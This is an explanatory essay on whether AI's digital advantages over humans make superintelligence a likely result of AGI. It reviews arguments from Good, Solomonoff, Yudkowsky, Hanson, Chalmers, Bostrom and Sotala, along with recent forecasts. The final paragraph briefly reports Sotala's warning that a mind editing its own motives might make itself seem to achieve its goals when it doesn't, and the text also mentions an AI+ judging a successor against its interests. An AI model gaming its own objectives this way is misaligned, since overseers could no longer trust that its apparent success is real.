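# Whether AI's advantages over humans make superintelligence a likely result of building AGI

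## The claim, its two routes and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that does most cognitive tasks about as well as a typical human. Superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans in virtually all domains. Since at least 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote about machines that design better machines, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that building AGI would probably lead to superintelligence. Much of the case rests on what a mind gains by running on a computer. Its operators can speed it up, copy it exactly, give it more memory, pass what one copy learns to the others and rewrite its design. Nobody can do this to a brain. These features are the digital advantages, and the argument from them is short:

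1. An AGI matches a typical human at most cognitive work.
2. Because it runs on computers, it also has the digital advantages.
3. Nothing cancels those advantages. (Weaknesses elsewhere, scarce hardware or falling returns might.)
4. So an AGI, or something that AGIs build, will probably become superintelligent.

Premise 1 is true by definition. Premise 2 is close to a plain fact about software, though the size of each advantage is open to dispute. Nearly all the disagreement is about premise 3.

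Some of the ways premise 3 could fail depend on people's choices and luck, and it helps to set these aside early. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) argued in steps from human-level AI to AI smarter than any human, and from there to superintelligence, with each step holding only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers kept the term narrow because if it covered everything that might prevent superintelligence, the conclusion would be nearly trivial. So a treaty against building superintelligence would leave the argument intact, while a discovery that smarter systems are no better at designing AI would damage it badly. Chalmers thought limited resources could be counted as a defeater or not.

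### Four different conclusions

People who discuss this argument often conflate four claims: that superintelligence is possible, that it is likely eventually, that it is likely soon after AGI, and that it will arrive abruptly. Evidence for one can be weak evidence for another.

The easiest claim to defend is that superintelligence is possible. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) argues that for AGI to be possible and superintelligence impossible, the general intelligence of machines would need a ceiling at roughly the human level. That could happen if, for every activity in which machines beat humans, such as chess, there were another in which humans beat machines, so that the two were equal overall. This would be a strange coincidence, and the paper concludes that superintelligence is "almost surely" possible. The balance also requires AGI to be worse than humans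 at some activities. A machine that beat humans at chess and matched them at everything else would be ahead overall.

In a survey of AI researchers, the typical respondent thought superintelligence unlikely soon after machines outperform human workers, but more likely than not in the long run. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports their estimates of how likely AI would be to be vastly better than humans two years and thirty years after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answers were 10% for two years and 60% for thirty. The two-year figure had been 10% in each of three rounds since 2016.

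Forecasters have predicted a shorter gap than the researchers did. The Metaculus question *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (Barnett, 2020) asked for the time between a weak AGI and the first superintelligent oracle, an AI that answers questions. Around the end of October 2025, the estimate was 22.4 months. For a superintelligent AI of any kind, it was 32.8 months, with a range from about 9 to 135. Weak AGI is an easier milestone than the researchers' starting point, which ought to have made the forecasters' interval longer. Different definitions of the endpoint may explain part of the difference, as may the two years of AI progress between the survey and the forecast, but the two groups still seem to disagree about how soon superintelligence would follow.

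(The word itself is elastic. Chalmers stipulated that "soon after" meant within decades, while thinking that "within years" would not be unreasonable.)

A further claim is that the transition to superintelligence would be abrupt. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated the speed of the transition as the skilled effort going into improving a system divided by how hard the system is to improve. He expected the effort to rise and the difficulty probably to fall. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, reports his conclusion that a fast or medium takeoff is likely and a slow one possible, though the summary's writer doubts that the argument holds. Someone who rejects the argument can still expect superintelligence soon after AGI. Most people would consider three years soon, and steady improvement over that period would not have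 to be called an explosion.

The discussion below covers whether superintelligence is likely eventually and whether it is likely soon after AGI. The claim that superintelligence is merely possible is too weak to be worth a long dispute, and how abruptly it would arrive matters mainly where that affects timing.

A good argument for a conclusion also doesn't necessarily make it likely. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) outlined "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive by about 2033. In a postscript ten years later, Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, that one could also outline a case against, and that he thought the probability, all things considered, was below 50%.

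### The direct route and the research route

The same 1998 paper describes both ways AGI might turn into superintelligence. One is the research route, in which AIs help to build better AIs, which then help to build even better ones. When the improved AI is also better at improving AI, the loop is called recursive self-improvement. If the loop is strong enough for progress to keep speeding up, the result is an intelligence explosion.

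In the other paragraph, Bostrom considered what would happen if no one improved the software and the AIs learned nothing new. He argued that they would still gain from faster processors. If hardware doubles in speed every eighteen months, an AI that thinks at human speed today would think twice as fast after eighteen months and thirty-two times as fast after seven and a half years. Bostrom called the outcome "weak superintelligence", meaning the abilities of a human brain at a much higher speed. This is the direct route, in which an AGI with a fixed design becomes superintelligent because people run it faster, in more copies and with more memory.

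Chalmers assumed that a very fast human-level mind is not a superintelligence, since he did not count a gain in speed with no other relevant change as a gain in intelligence. Bostrom's 2014 book was more permissive and distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which are described in *Superintelligence 5*, another summary from the same reading group. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together, and it improves when it gains members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that are beyond humans in practice, much as human tasks are beyond other animals. The direct route leads most naturally to speed and collective superintelligence, while quality superintelligence is harder to get without changing the design.

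Speed and the number of copies are not interchangeable either. The summary's example is looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. Copies help most with work that divides into parts, and they have to spend some effort communicating.

The main reason to distinguish the two routes is that they can fail separately. If intelligence is so hard to improve that years of work by human and artificial AI researchers yield almost nothing, the research route fails, but people can still run more copies of the existing AGI by buying more chips. If each copy is so expensive to run that only a few hundred exist, the direct route is severely weakened. The research route is weaker too, but a few hundred tireless researchers might be enough to find a cheaper design.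 An objection based on hardware is the most general, because both running copies and testing research ideas require chips.

One route can also lead to the other. Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence differ in which tasks they do well at first, but each could eventually be used to produce the others. Showing that a million fast copies of an AGI are not superintelligent is therefore not enough to refute the claim, because those copies could develop superintelligence by doing AI research.

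### Training, running and returns

Judging either route takes a few ideas from computing, starting with the difference between training a model and running it. Training uses data to set the model's internal numbers, which is slow and expensive. Running the model uses those numbers to do work. In a 2025 analysis of the "train once, deploy many" property, the research group Epoch AI noted that developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of GPUs (the specialised chips that do most AI computation), while each running copy, or instance, needs only a few dozen. If training took 30,000 chips and an instance takes 30, the same chips can run a thousand instances on the day training ends, whereas training a human surgeon produces one surgeon.

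Estimates of the number of copies vary widely. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites a 2024 estimate of "millions" by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. One set of chips can work on many tasks at a time, so the number depends heavily on what counts as a copy. It also falls as models use more computation on each task. Forethought points out that if a new model needs a hundred times as much computation per task, its developer can deploy it on only 1% as many tasks.

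Extra chips can pay off twice over, because a developer can use them to run more copies and also to train a better model. Epoch AI put this in a simple formula. If $T$ is the computation spent on training and $I$ the computation spent on running, output is proportional to

$$I \cdot T^{c}$$

where $c$ measures how well extra training substitutes for extra running. Epoch AI's earlier work suggested a value around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At $c = 1$, doubling all the chips doubles $I$ and doubles $T$, and output goes up fourfold. This cannot continue without limit, since training can stand in for running only over a few orders of magnitude, and past some point more training no longer helps with a given task. The formula is also about the amount of useful work, which can quadruple without the system becoming able to do anything harder than before.

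Better algorithms have much the same effect as more chips, so effective compute is defined as the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A company that doubles its chips and finds a method that needs a third of the computation has six times the effective compute. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiplied three yearly growth factors for the whole field: 1.5 for computation per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they rounded down to tenfold a year.

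Tenfold growth in effective compute may not bring tenfold growth in ability. Returns diminish when each further unit of effort, computation or intelligence brings less improvement than the last. Chalmers gave an example in which a 10% gain in intelligence allows the next generation of AI a gain of only 5%, the one after that 2.5%, and so on. Even if this continued forever, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting point. If every generation gained 10% instead, intelligence would more than double in eight generations.

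Progress can continue despite diminishing returns, however, if an outside input keeps growing. Chalmers's example has no such input, because each step depends only on the step before. Suppose that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount of ability. Returns then diminish steeply, but if effective compute grows tenfold a year, ability still rises by that amount each year. Genewein and colleagues treat this steady rise as the slow case. In their fast case, ability rises in proportion to effective compute and so grows exponentially. Anyone who objects that returns diminish therefore has to say how fast they fall and how long the inputs can keep growing.

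### How high the bar stands

How far AGI is from superintelligence depends on how each is defined, and the sources define them very differently. Genewein and colleagues set AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They add that the first AGI will already be superhuman on many of these tasks, because the abilities of AI systems are uneven. By the time a system's weak areas reach human level and it qualifies as AGI, it will have long surpassed people in its strong areas, so it will already be part of the way to superintelligence.

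The more capable a system must be to count as AGI, the smaller the gap between AGI and superintelligence. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) objects to the phrase "human-level" by asking "which humans, and at which capabilities", and sets full AGI at or above the top human level. No living person is at the top in every field, so an AI that was would already outclass any individual. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) goes further. It takes AGI to have all the capabilities that humans have only in part, concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, and says that the debate about the speed of the transition is settled "from definitions". But this only moves all the difficulty to the question of whether anyone can build AGI in that sense.

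Definitions of superintelligence also differ. In 1998, Bostrom defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He excluded companies and the scientific community, arguing that they are not intellects and that they do many things worse than one person does, such as holding a conversation in real time. Chalmers required a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

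Genewein and colleagues measure superintelligence against organisations. To qualify, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it should do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 so that they can't first build a superintelligence and use it to solve the problem. This standard is far more demanding than beating the best individual, although it allows millions of instances working in parallel to count as one system. In their view, an AI that only matched experts across a broad range of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between AGI and a system that meets the full standard.

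By a rough calculation, the direct route would need either many copies of an AGI or very fast ones to meet the DeepMind bar. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years do 200,000 years of expert work. Doing that much work in one year would take 200,000 copies of an AGI at human speed, or 20,000 copies at ten times human speed. If millions of copies are available, there are enough of them even at human speed. If there are only a thousand, each would have to run two hundred times as fast as a person.

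But the copies are at the median human level on most tasks, and they have to beat experts. That may hardly matter for work that divides into many small, easy tasks. But on a mathematical problem that a typical person could not follow, 200,000 years of typical human effort might produce nothing, unless the AGI was already superhuman in that subject. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that running more instances of the same system does not make any of them more intelligent. They still think that large organisations of instances could be collectively much more capable, but leave open how the instances would have to be organised.

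## 1965–2010: self-design and speed as reasons to expect superintelligence

### Good's argument and its missing step

I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes an earlier version of the idea that Good published in 1959, and a 1951 remark by Alan Turing that thinking machines would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".

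Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. People build a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine is a better designer of machines than any human.
4. So it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The new machine is a better designer still, and the process repeats.

Step 1 assumes much more than AGI. Good addressed this point in his reply to B. V. Bowden, who had told British television viewers in 1962 that it was pointless to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build such a machine, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

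He gave no calculation for the figure of two, but an earlier essay shows the kind of reasoning he used. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) guessed that the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, but "a further small percentage increase in cost" would then reach the baby Newton and beyond. He reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce a baby, but only about a million of those years involved creatures in human form. This is decent evidence that the gap in intelligence between an ordinary human and a brilliant one is small. It is much weaker evidence about the gap between Newton and something far more intelligent, because evolution never produced such a thing.

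The main gap in the argument is between steps 3 and 4. Chalmers filled part of it by arguing that a machine better than humans at designing machines can build something better than the best machine humans can build. Since humans built the first machine, it can build one better than itself. But Good compared the machine with "any man", and a large community working for decades would probably have built it. A machine could out-design each member of that community without out-designing the community as a whole. Good had a partial answer in 1962. He expected machines to communicate so closely that they could act as one, while human committees have to rely on speech, which is slow.

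The other problem, which is harder to answer, is that the definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't settle how much better the next machine will be. Even the best engineer cannmake a steel bridge stronger than steel allows. Similarly, if the first ultraintelligent machine is already close to the best that its materials and methods permit, a far better designer will be able to improve it only slightly. Good's argument therefore rests on the unstated premise that a machine better than humans at everything can improve its own design by a worthwhile amount, and that its successors can keep doing so. This may well be true, but it depends on how hard minds are to improve, which no definition can establish.

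Good was less certain in 1962 than "unquestionably" suggests. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a limit, though he thought it "odds on" that there was none. In a note, he wondered whether any brain above a certain size, real or artificial, would have organisational problems it could not overcome, as companies and countries can. But he preferred to explain why people are not cleverer by the size of their heads, which may be about as large as they can be without making people top-heavy, a limit that would not apply to a machine.

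Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends little on the advantages of being digital. It would apply equally to a biological mind that could design better biological minds. Good did expect computers to have perhaps a million-fold advantage over the brain in pulse speed, but he doubted that speed alone would be enough, because the brain does so much at once. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too.

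### The speed argument and its infinity

Twenty years later, the argument centred on copying and cheap hardware. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Solomonoff (1985) imagined a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and computer science. Training the first one would be very expensive, but training the next would cost little because its owners could transfer the first one's memory. He thought that within about ten years, people could build ten thousand duplicates, which together would roughly match the whole computer science community.

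Let $c$ be the size of that community, counting both people and machines, with $c = 1$ at the start. Let $x$ be the computing power that a dollar buys, and $R$ the yearly spending on new machines. Solomonoff's two equations are

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = Ac$$

In the first, money turns into additional researchers, and cheaper computing makes each dollar go further. In the second, the price of computing falls faster when more researchers work on it. Solomonoff chose $A$ so that the original community would halve the price every four years, which means that a community twice as large halves it in two. Combining the equations gives

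$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A(c^2-1)}{2} + R$$

Because growth depends on the square of $c$, the community becomes infinitely large after a finite time. Solomonoff found that this takes 4.62 years with $R = 1$, which is enough money to buy a second community every year at the starting price. It takes 11.11 years with a tenth of the money and 21.51 years with a hundredth, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the time less than five times as long.

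He also estimated when the "infinity point" would arrive. In 1985, a computer with the power of a human brain might have cost $10 million, and ten thousand of them $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring that total down to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the infinity point about eleven years later, around 2036.

Solomonoff predicted growth of at least a hundredfold rather than the model's infinity, writing that an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped being valid. He also identified the model's weakest part as its assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Past declines had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and for those not yet discovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". The programs of the day also offered little support for a self-improving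 loop. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had succeeded in several other areas but had not devised good rules of thumb for itself.

Solomonoff's researchers multiply. In the version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on AI risk, they speed up. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a four-line argument on a futurist mailing list, started from the observation that computing power doubles every two years. Once the researchers are themselves computers, it doubles every two years *of their own time*. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on:

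$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4$$

An infinite number of doublings fits into four years.

What produces the infinity is the assumption that every doubling requires the same amount of thinking, no matter how many came before. The economist Robin Hanson had just objected, in the same exchange, that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take *longer* to improve further. Yudkowsky's answer was that recursive Moore's Law could outrun any task "no matter *how* it scales up". That is a mistake, and his own series shows why. Suppose each doubling takes $h$ times as much thinking as the one before. The $n$th doubling then takes $2h^{n-1}$ years of the researchers' time, but they are running $2^{n-1}$ times as fast, so in calendar years it takes

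$$2\left(\frac{h}{2}\right)^{n-1}$$

Four values of $h$ give very different futures:

| Difficulty of each doubling relative to the last ($h$) | Calendar years for the first four doublings | Years until ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | 227 |

If $h$ is below 2, the series has a finite sum and speed goes to infinity, at least on paper. At exactly 2, the extra speed just offsets the extra difficulty, and progress continues at its old exponential rate. Above 2, progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting faster. The outcome therefore depends on Hanson's question of how the difficulty scales.

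How quickly the first doublings come, though, matters more than whether speed ever becomes infinite. If $h$ is 1 and some physical limit stops progress after ten doublings, the researchers still become a thousand times faster in four years. If $h$ is 1.9, speed still becomes infinite after forty years, but the first ten doublings take sixteen years, not much less than the twenty they would take at the ordinary rate of progress.

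The series also depends on all of the work speeding up. If each new generation of chips spends six months in a factory that runs at its usual pace, no doubling can take less than six months, and speed no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, whatever the value of $h$. Progress could still be four times as fast as the old trend.

Hanson (1996), in a reply under the same heading, also objected that computing power is not smartness and that Yudkowsky had given no reason to think computing power would double every two subjective years. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, pointed out that over the previous half-century, hardware progress had not sped up in proportion to the number of people working on it. He had no figures and asked other readers for some, but few people would expect doubling the workforce next year to halve the doubling time.

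What this implies for AI depends on why extra people help so little. If each doubling was getting harder, fast AI researchers would face the same problem. If the extra people were duplicating each other's work or waiting for each other's results, that would be a reason to doubt that Solomonoff's ten thousand copies would help much, but not to doubt that a smaller number of very fast researchers would. Hanson's observation is consistent with both explanations.

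Within hours, Yudkowsky (1998) conceded in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* that the scenario, taken literally, "does not describe a plausible situation", because nothing justified a constant doubling time that went on forever. He had meant it to illustrate positive feedback. He also thought it understated the case, since it covered only gains in speed, not in intelligence.

In *Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", something better than that. "Imagine running a dog mind at very high speed," he wrote, and asked whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. The example shows that speed cannot make up for every deficit, but it is less clear that it applies to AGI, since dogs do no research.

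Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and thought it would create still more intelligent successors ever more quickly. He also thought this might not happen if nobody could automate the design work needed for better hardware. Hardware performance would then begin to level off, leaving people with very powerful machines but no way to improve them further.

### A few insights or thousands

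Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in late 2008, in a long series of blog posts about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. By then they were arguing less about hardware than about where new ability comes from. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company whose tools help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson wrote that tools do improve one another, but that bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

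The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools never seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped the team much. He argued that most tools require "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

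Yudkowsky thought that a few insights might be enough if they went into a single system that could then improve itself. In his comments on Hanson's posts, he stressed "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought that this, together with the way early gains make later ones easier, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. The distinction is reasonable, because Engelbart's software gave his engineers better ways to write and share documents but did not change their brains, while an AI that improves its own design changes the system that does the designing. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

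Neither Engelbart nor Yudkowsky had much evidence. Engelbart had one team, with a weak self-improvement loop and a funding problem. Yudkowsky also had one case, the human brain, and it was slightly awkward for his argument because evolution slowly redesigned brains, rather than brains redesigning themselves. The success of humans shows that a better kind of mind can have enormous effects, but not that such a mind can easily find the next improvement.

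Hanson expected the size of one competitor's lead to depend partly on how "lumpy" a design is, meaning how much its quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. If minds are not lumpy, a small project is unlikely to leave everyone else behind, but that doesn't make superintelligence unlikely. A hundred thousand copies of an AGI are a large community of builders and users, and they could produce thousands of small insights, unless copies of one mind keep having the same ideas. Hanson's argument is therefore better evidence against an abrupt takeover by one team than against the research route as a whole.

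### Chalmers's premises

The argument still lacked a careful statement of what a sceptic would have to deny, and Chalmers supplied one in 2010. Chalmers used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. The argument has three premises, each of them subject to the condition "absent defeaters":

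1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concluded that AI++, his term for superintelligence, would arrive within centuries. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhere over one-half.

He supported premise 1 by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, human engineers should also be able to. Anyone who asks what happens after AGI has already assumed this premise.

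Premise 2 rests on the idea of an extendible method. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent ones. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be either, since past a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. But if programmers write an AI directly, or obtain it through machine learning or artificial evolution, they can probably improve the program or the algorithm soon afterwards. Even a method that isn't extendible could help people find one that is, for example if emulated brains on fast hardware worked on the problem.

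Building AI by an extendible method doesn't quite guarantee AI+, although Chalmers held that AI+ follows immediately from the definition. The definition guarantees only a system more intelligent than the last one. AI+ has to be more intelligent than the most intelligent human alive, and the first AI may be no more intelligent than the average human. Reaching AI+ may therefore take several rounds of improvement, and the method could stop being easy to improve partway. Good's evolutionary argument reduces this concern, because if the range of human intelligence is narrow, a few rounds should be enough.

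Premise 3 is a cleaned-up version of Good's argument. The first AI+ is AI₁, its creator is AI₀, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. AI₁ creates AI₂, which creates AI₃, and each is more intelligent than its creator by at least δ. If this continues long enough, the result is superintelligence.

The step from each system to the next depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Good had assumed a version of this without stating or quantifying it. If AI₁ is 10% more intelligent than AI₀, it can create something at least 10% more intelligent than anything AI₀ could create. Since AI₀ created AI₁, AI₂ can be at least 10% more intelligent than AI₁.

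Chalmers required the thesis to hold only for one type of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, that takes 49 generations.

Calling a system "10% more intelligent" assumes a scale, and the choice of scale can change the argument's result. Chalmers noted that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled one, such as its logarithm. He therefore limited it to measures that roughly fit people's intuitions, and also restated it without referring to intelligence. This version assumes a capacity G, perhaps programming ability, such that systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems with G. It also assumes that a capacity people care about,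 H, perhaps scientific reasoning, rises when G rises enough. If people can create a system with more G than they have themselves, both G and H explode. Denying that intelligence is a single thing therefore does little to weaken the argument.

### What could stop the sequence

Chalmers sorted the ways the argument could fail into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles.

The structural obstacles are cases in which no capacity amplifies itself. First, humans might be near the upper limit of possible intelligence, though Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop there. Second, higher intelligence might be possible but beyond human ability to create. Third, returns might diminish, which he considered perhaps the most serious obstacle of the three. He replied that a 10% gain could just as well lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10%, since a fairly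 small difference in ability separated Turing, who designed a computer, from an average person, who designs nothing of importance. The example is suggestive, but Turing is one man, chosen because he succeeded, in a field whose first great discoveries had yet to be made. Chalmers also replied that a modest gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would produce at least some of the same effects, which amounts to falling back on the direct route.

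A correlation obstacle arises if G increases rapidly but other abilities don't improve much with it. For example, programs might become excellent at writing programs but remain mediocre at science or diplomacy. Chalmers regarded the strength of these correlations as an open question, but he pointed out that a brilliant designer can build something with an ability the designer lacks.

The manifestation obstacles are defeaters, such as wars and bans, that could stop an intelligence explosion. Chalmers acknowledged that most feedback loops in nature eventually stop for lack of something like energy, but he thought that motives were most likely to stop an explosion. Humans might be reluctant to continue, or an AI+ might decide that creating a successor was not in its interests.

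The three main premises entail the conclusion, and the reasoning behind premise 3 is a valid mathematical induction as long as δ is a fixed ratio. (If δ were a fixed amount, then on some scales the steps might never add up to superintelligence.) But anyone who accepts that each generation can improve on itself by the same percentage as the last has already accepted nearly everything in dispute, and the support for that claim is a few plausible examples.

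The conclusion is also very sensitive to any decline in the gains from one generation to the next. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, each gain is half the previous one, but a much gentler decline is almost as damaging to the argument. If each gain is nine-tenths of the one before, so that the first generation gains 10%, the second 9% and the third 8.1%, intelligence never reaches even 2.7 times its starting level. With a constant 10% gain, it would pass a hundred times that level by the 49th generation. It would be difficult to tell the two patterns apart from the first few generations. Growing outside inputs could still sustain progress in the declining case, but self-design would then no longer be the main cause.

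The timing needs separate support, because the induction is over generations, not years. At two years each, 49 generations take almost a century, while at one month each they take about four years. If every generation takes the same time, proportional improvement is exponential growth, and Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, has observed that a savings account paying 1% also grows exponentially without causing a "wealth explosion". Chalmers justified "soon after" by adding that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the brain. This is the first digital advantage in his argument, and it again raises Hanson's question of whether the work gets harder faster than the workers speed up.

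Twenty-six contributions to a symposium discussed the paper. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the proportionality thesis.

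## 2012–2014: lists of digital advantages and how they combine

Chalmers used fast hardware mainly to support the words "soon after" in his argument. Other writers of the time started from the hardware and software, and listed what a mind would gain by running on a computer. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) gives the fullest list, covering both AGIs and uploads (human minds copied from a brain into software). It includes hardware advantages, self-improvement advantages, co-operative advantages, and human handicaps that a digital mind might avoid.

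### Speed, size and memory

A processor with greater serial power finishes each step sooner, so a mind running on it has more thoughts in a day. Sotala pointed out that small differences add up, because a mind that is 10% faster gains more than an extra month every year.

Bostrom's 2014 book gives the best-known figures for how large the difference could be, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, while light carries them between processors at 300 million metres a second.

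One processor cycle does much less than one firing of a neuron, and the brain has nearly a hundred billion neurons working at once, so Bostrom's figures don't show that a digital mind could think ten million times as fast as a person. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a more recent version of the comparison, allows a thousand transistor operations for the work of one firing. With Bostrom's figures, that still leaves a factor of ten thousand, but only if there are enough processors to do the work of all the neurons at the same time. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) also thought that digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than humans if they had enough hardware.

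In 2012, nobody knew how much computing power a digital mind would need. The estimates that Sotala collected ranged from $10^{11}$ operations per second for an AGI to $10^{25}$ for an upload. Folding@home, a network of 290,000 volunteers' computers, could perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second. That would be enough to run ten thousand AGIs at the lowest estimate, but only one ten-billionth of what an upload would need at the highest.

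The clock speeds are better evidence for the narrower claim that AI would have an advantage in long chains of reasoning. Neurons are so slow that anything the brain does in under a second can use only about a hundred steps in sequence. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, counted the ability to run longer sequences as a separate advantage for AI, and Bostrom agreed. Many useful algorithms can't be split into parts that run in parallel. A digital mind could run them quickly and still do the kind of parallel work the brain does.

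A computer can also be far bigger than a brain, which has to fit inside a skull. Bostrom calculated that if a signal must travel between any two parts of a mind and back within ten milliseconds, a biological brain can be no larger than 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic one could be the size of a dwarf planet. The biological limit is about eighty times the volume of a human brain, so signal delay is probably not what has kept human brains small. A faster mind would have to be smaller, though. If it ran a million times as fast as a person, the equivalent round trip could take no more than ten billionths of a second. Light covers three metres in that time, so the whole mind would have to fit within about a metre and a half.

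Adding parallel processors doesn't speed up a single chain of thought, but Sotala suggested that it could let a mind follow more lines of thought at once and take more into account in each decision, much as a larger working memory would. Human working memory holds only four or five items, and Bostrom thought that a mind with room for more might directly see relationships that people have to work out step by step. As evidence, Sotala noted that brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and between species. This evidence is fairly weak, since a sperm whale's brain is about five times the size of a human's. How much a mind gains from extra capacity must depend on whether its design can use it.

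### Redesigning the mind

The self-improvement advantages depend mainly on how easy minds are to understand and modify. In the simplest case, an AGI finds a paper describing a better version of an algorithm it uses and switches to that version. To show how much algorithms can matter, Sotala cites a standard production-planning problem on which performance improved 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003. Faster computers account for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. Production planning has an exact mathematical statement, so anyone can tell which of two algorithms is better, but much of what people mean by general intelligence can't be stated that exactly.

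A bolder possibility is to add new mental modules, parts of a mind that specialise in one kind of information. People recognise faces more easily than they solve geometry problems, even though recognising a face takes far more computation, because the brain has dedicated machinery for vision. Bostrom expected a mind with similar machinery for engineering or programming to have a big advantage over one that relies on general-purpose thinking. Sotala described Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", which would perceive that two differently written programs do the same thing, much as people see a blue object as blue under both yellow and red light. A module for designing modules would be especially valuable, because any improvement to it would help with all the others. Nobody had built any of these modules, and the case for them was an analogy with evolved brains.

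Motives might be adjustable too. An AGI need not get bored, and an upload's owner could save a copy of it when it was rested and restore that copy whenever it grew tired. Sotala warned that a mind that could change its own motives might alter them so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't, and then have no wish to repair the damage.

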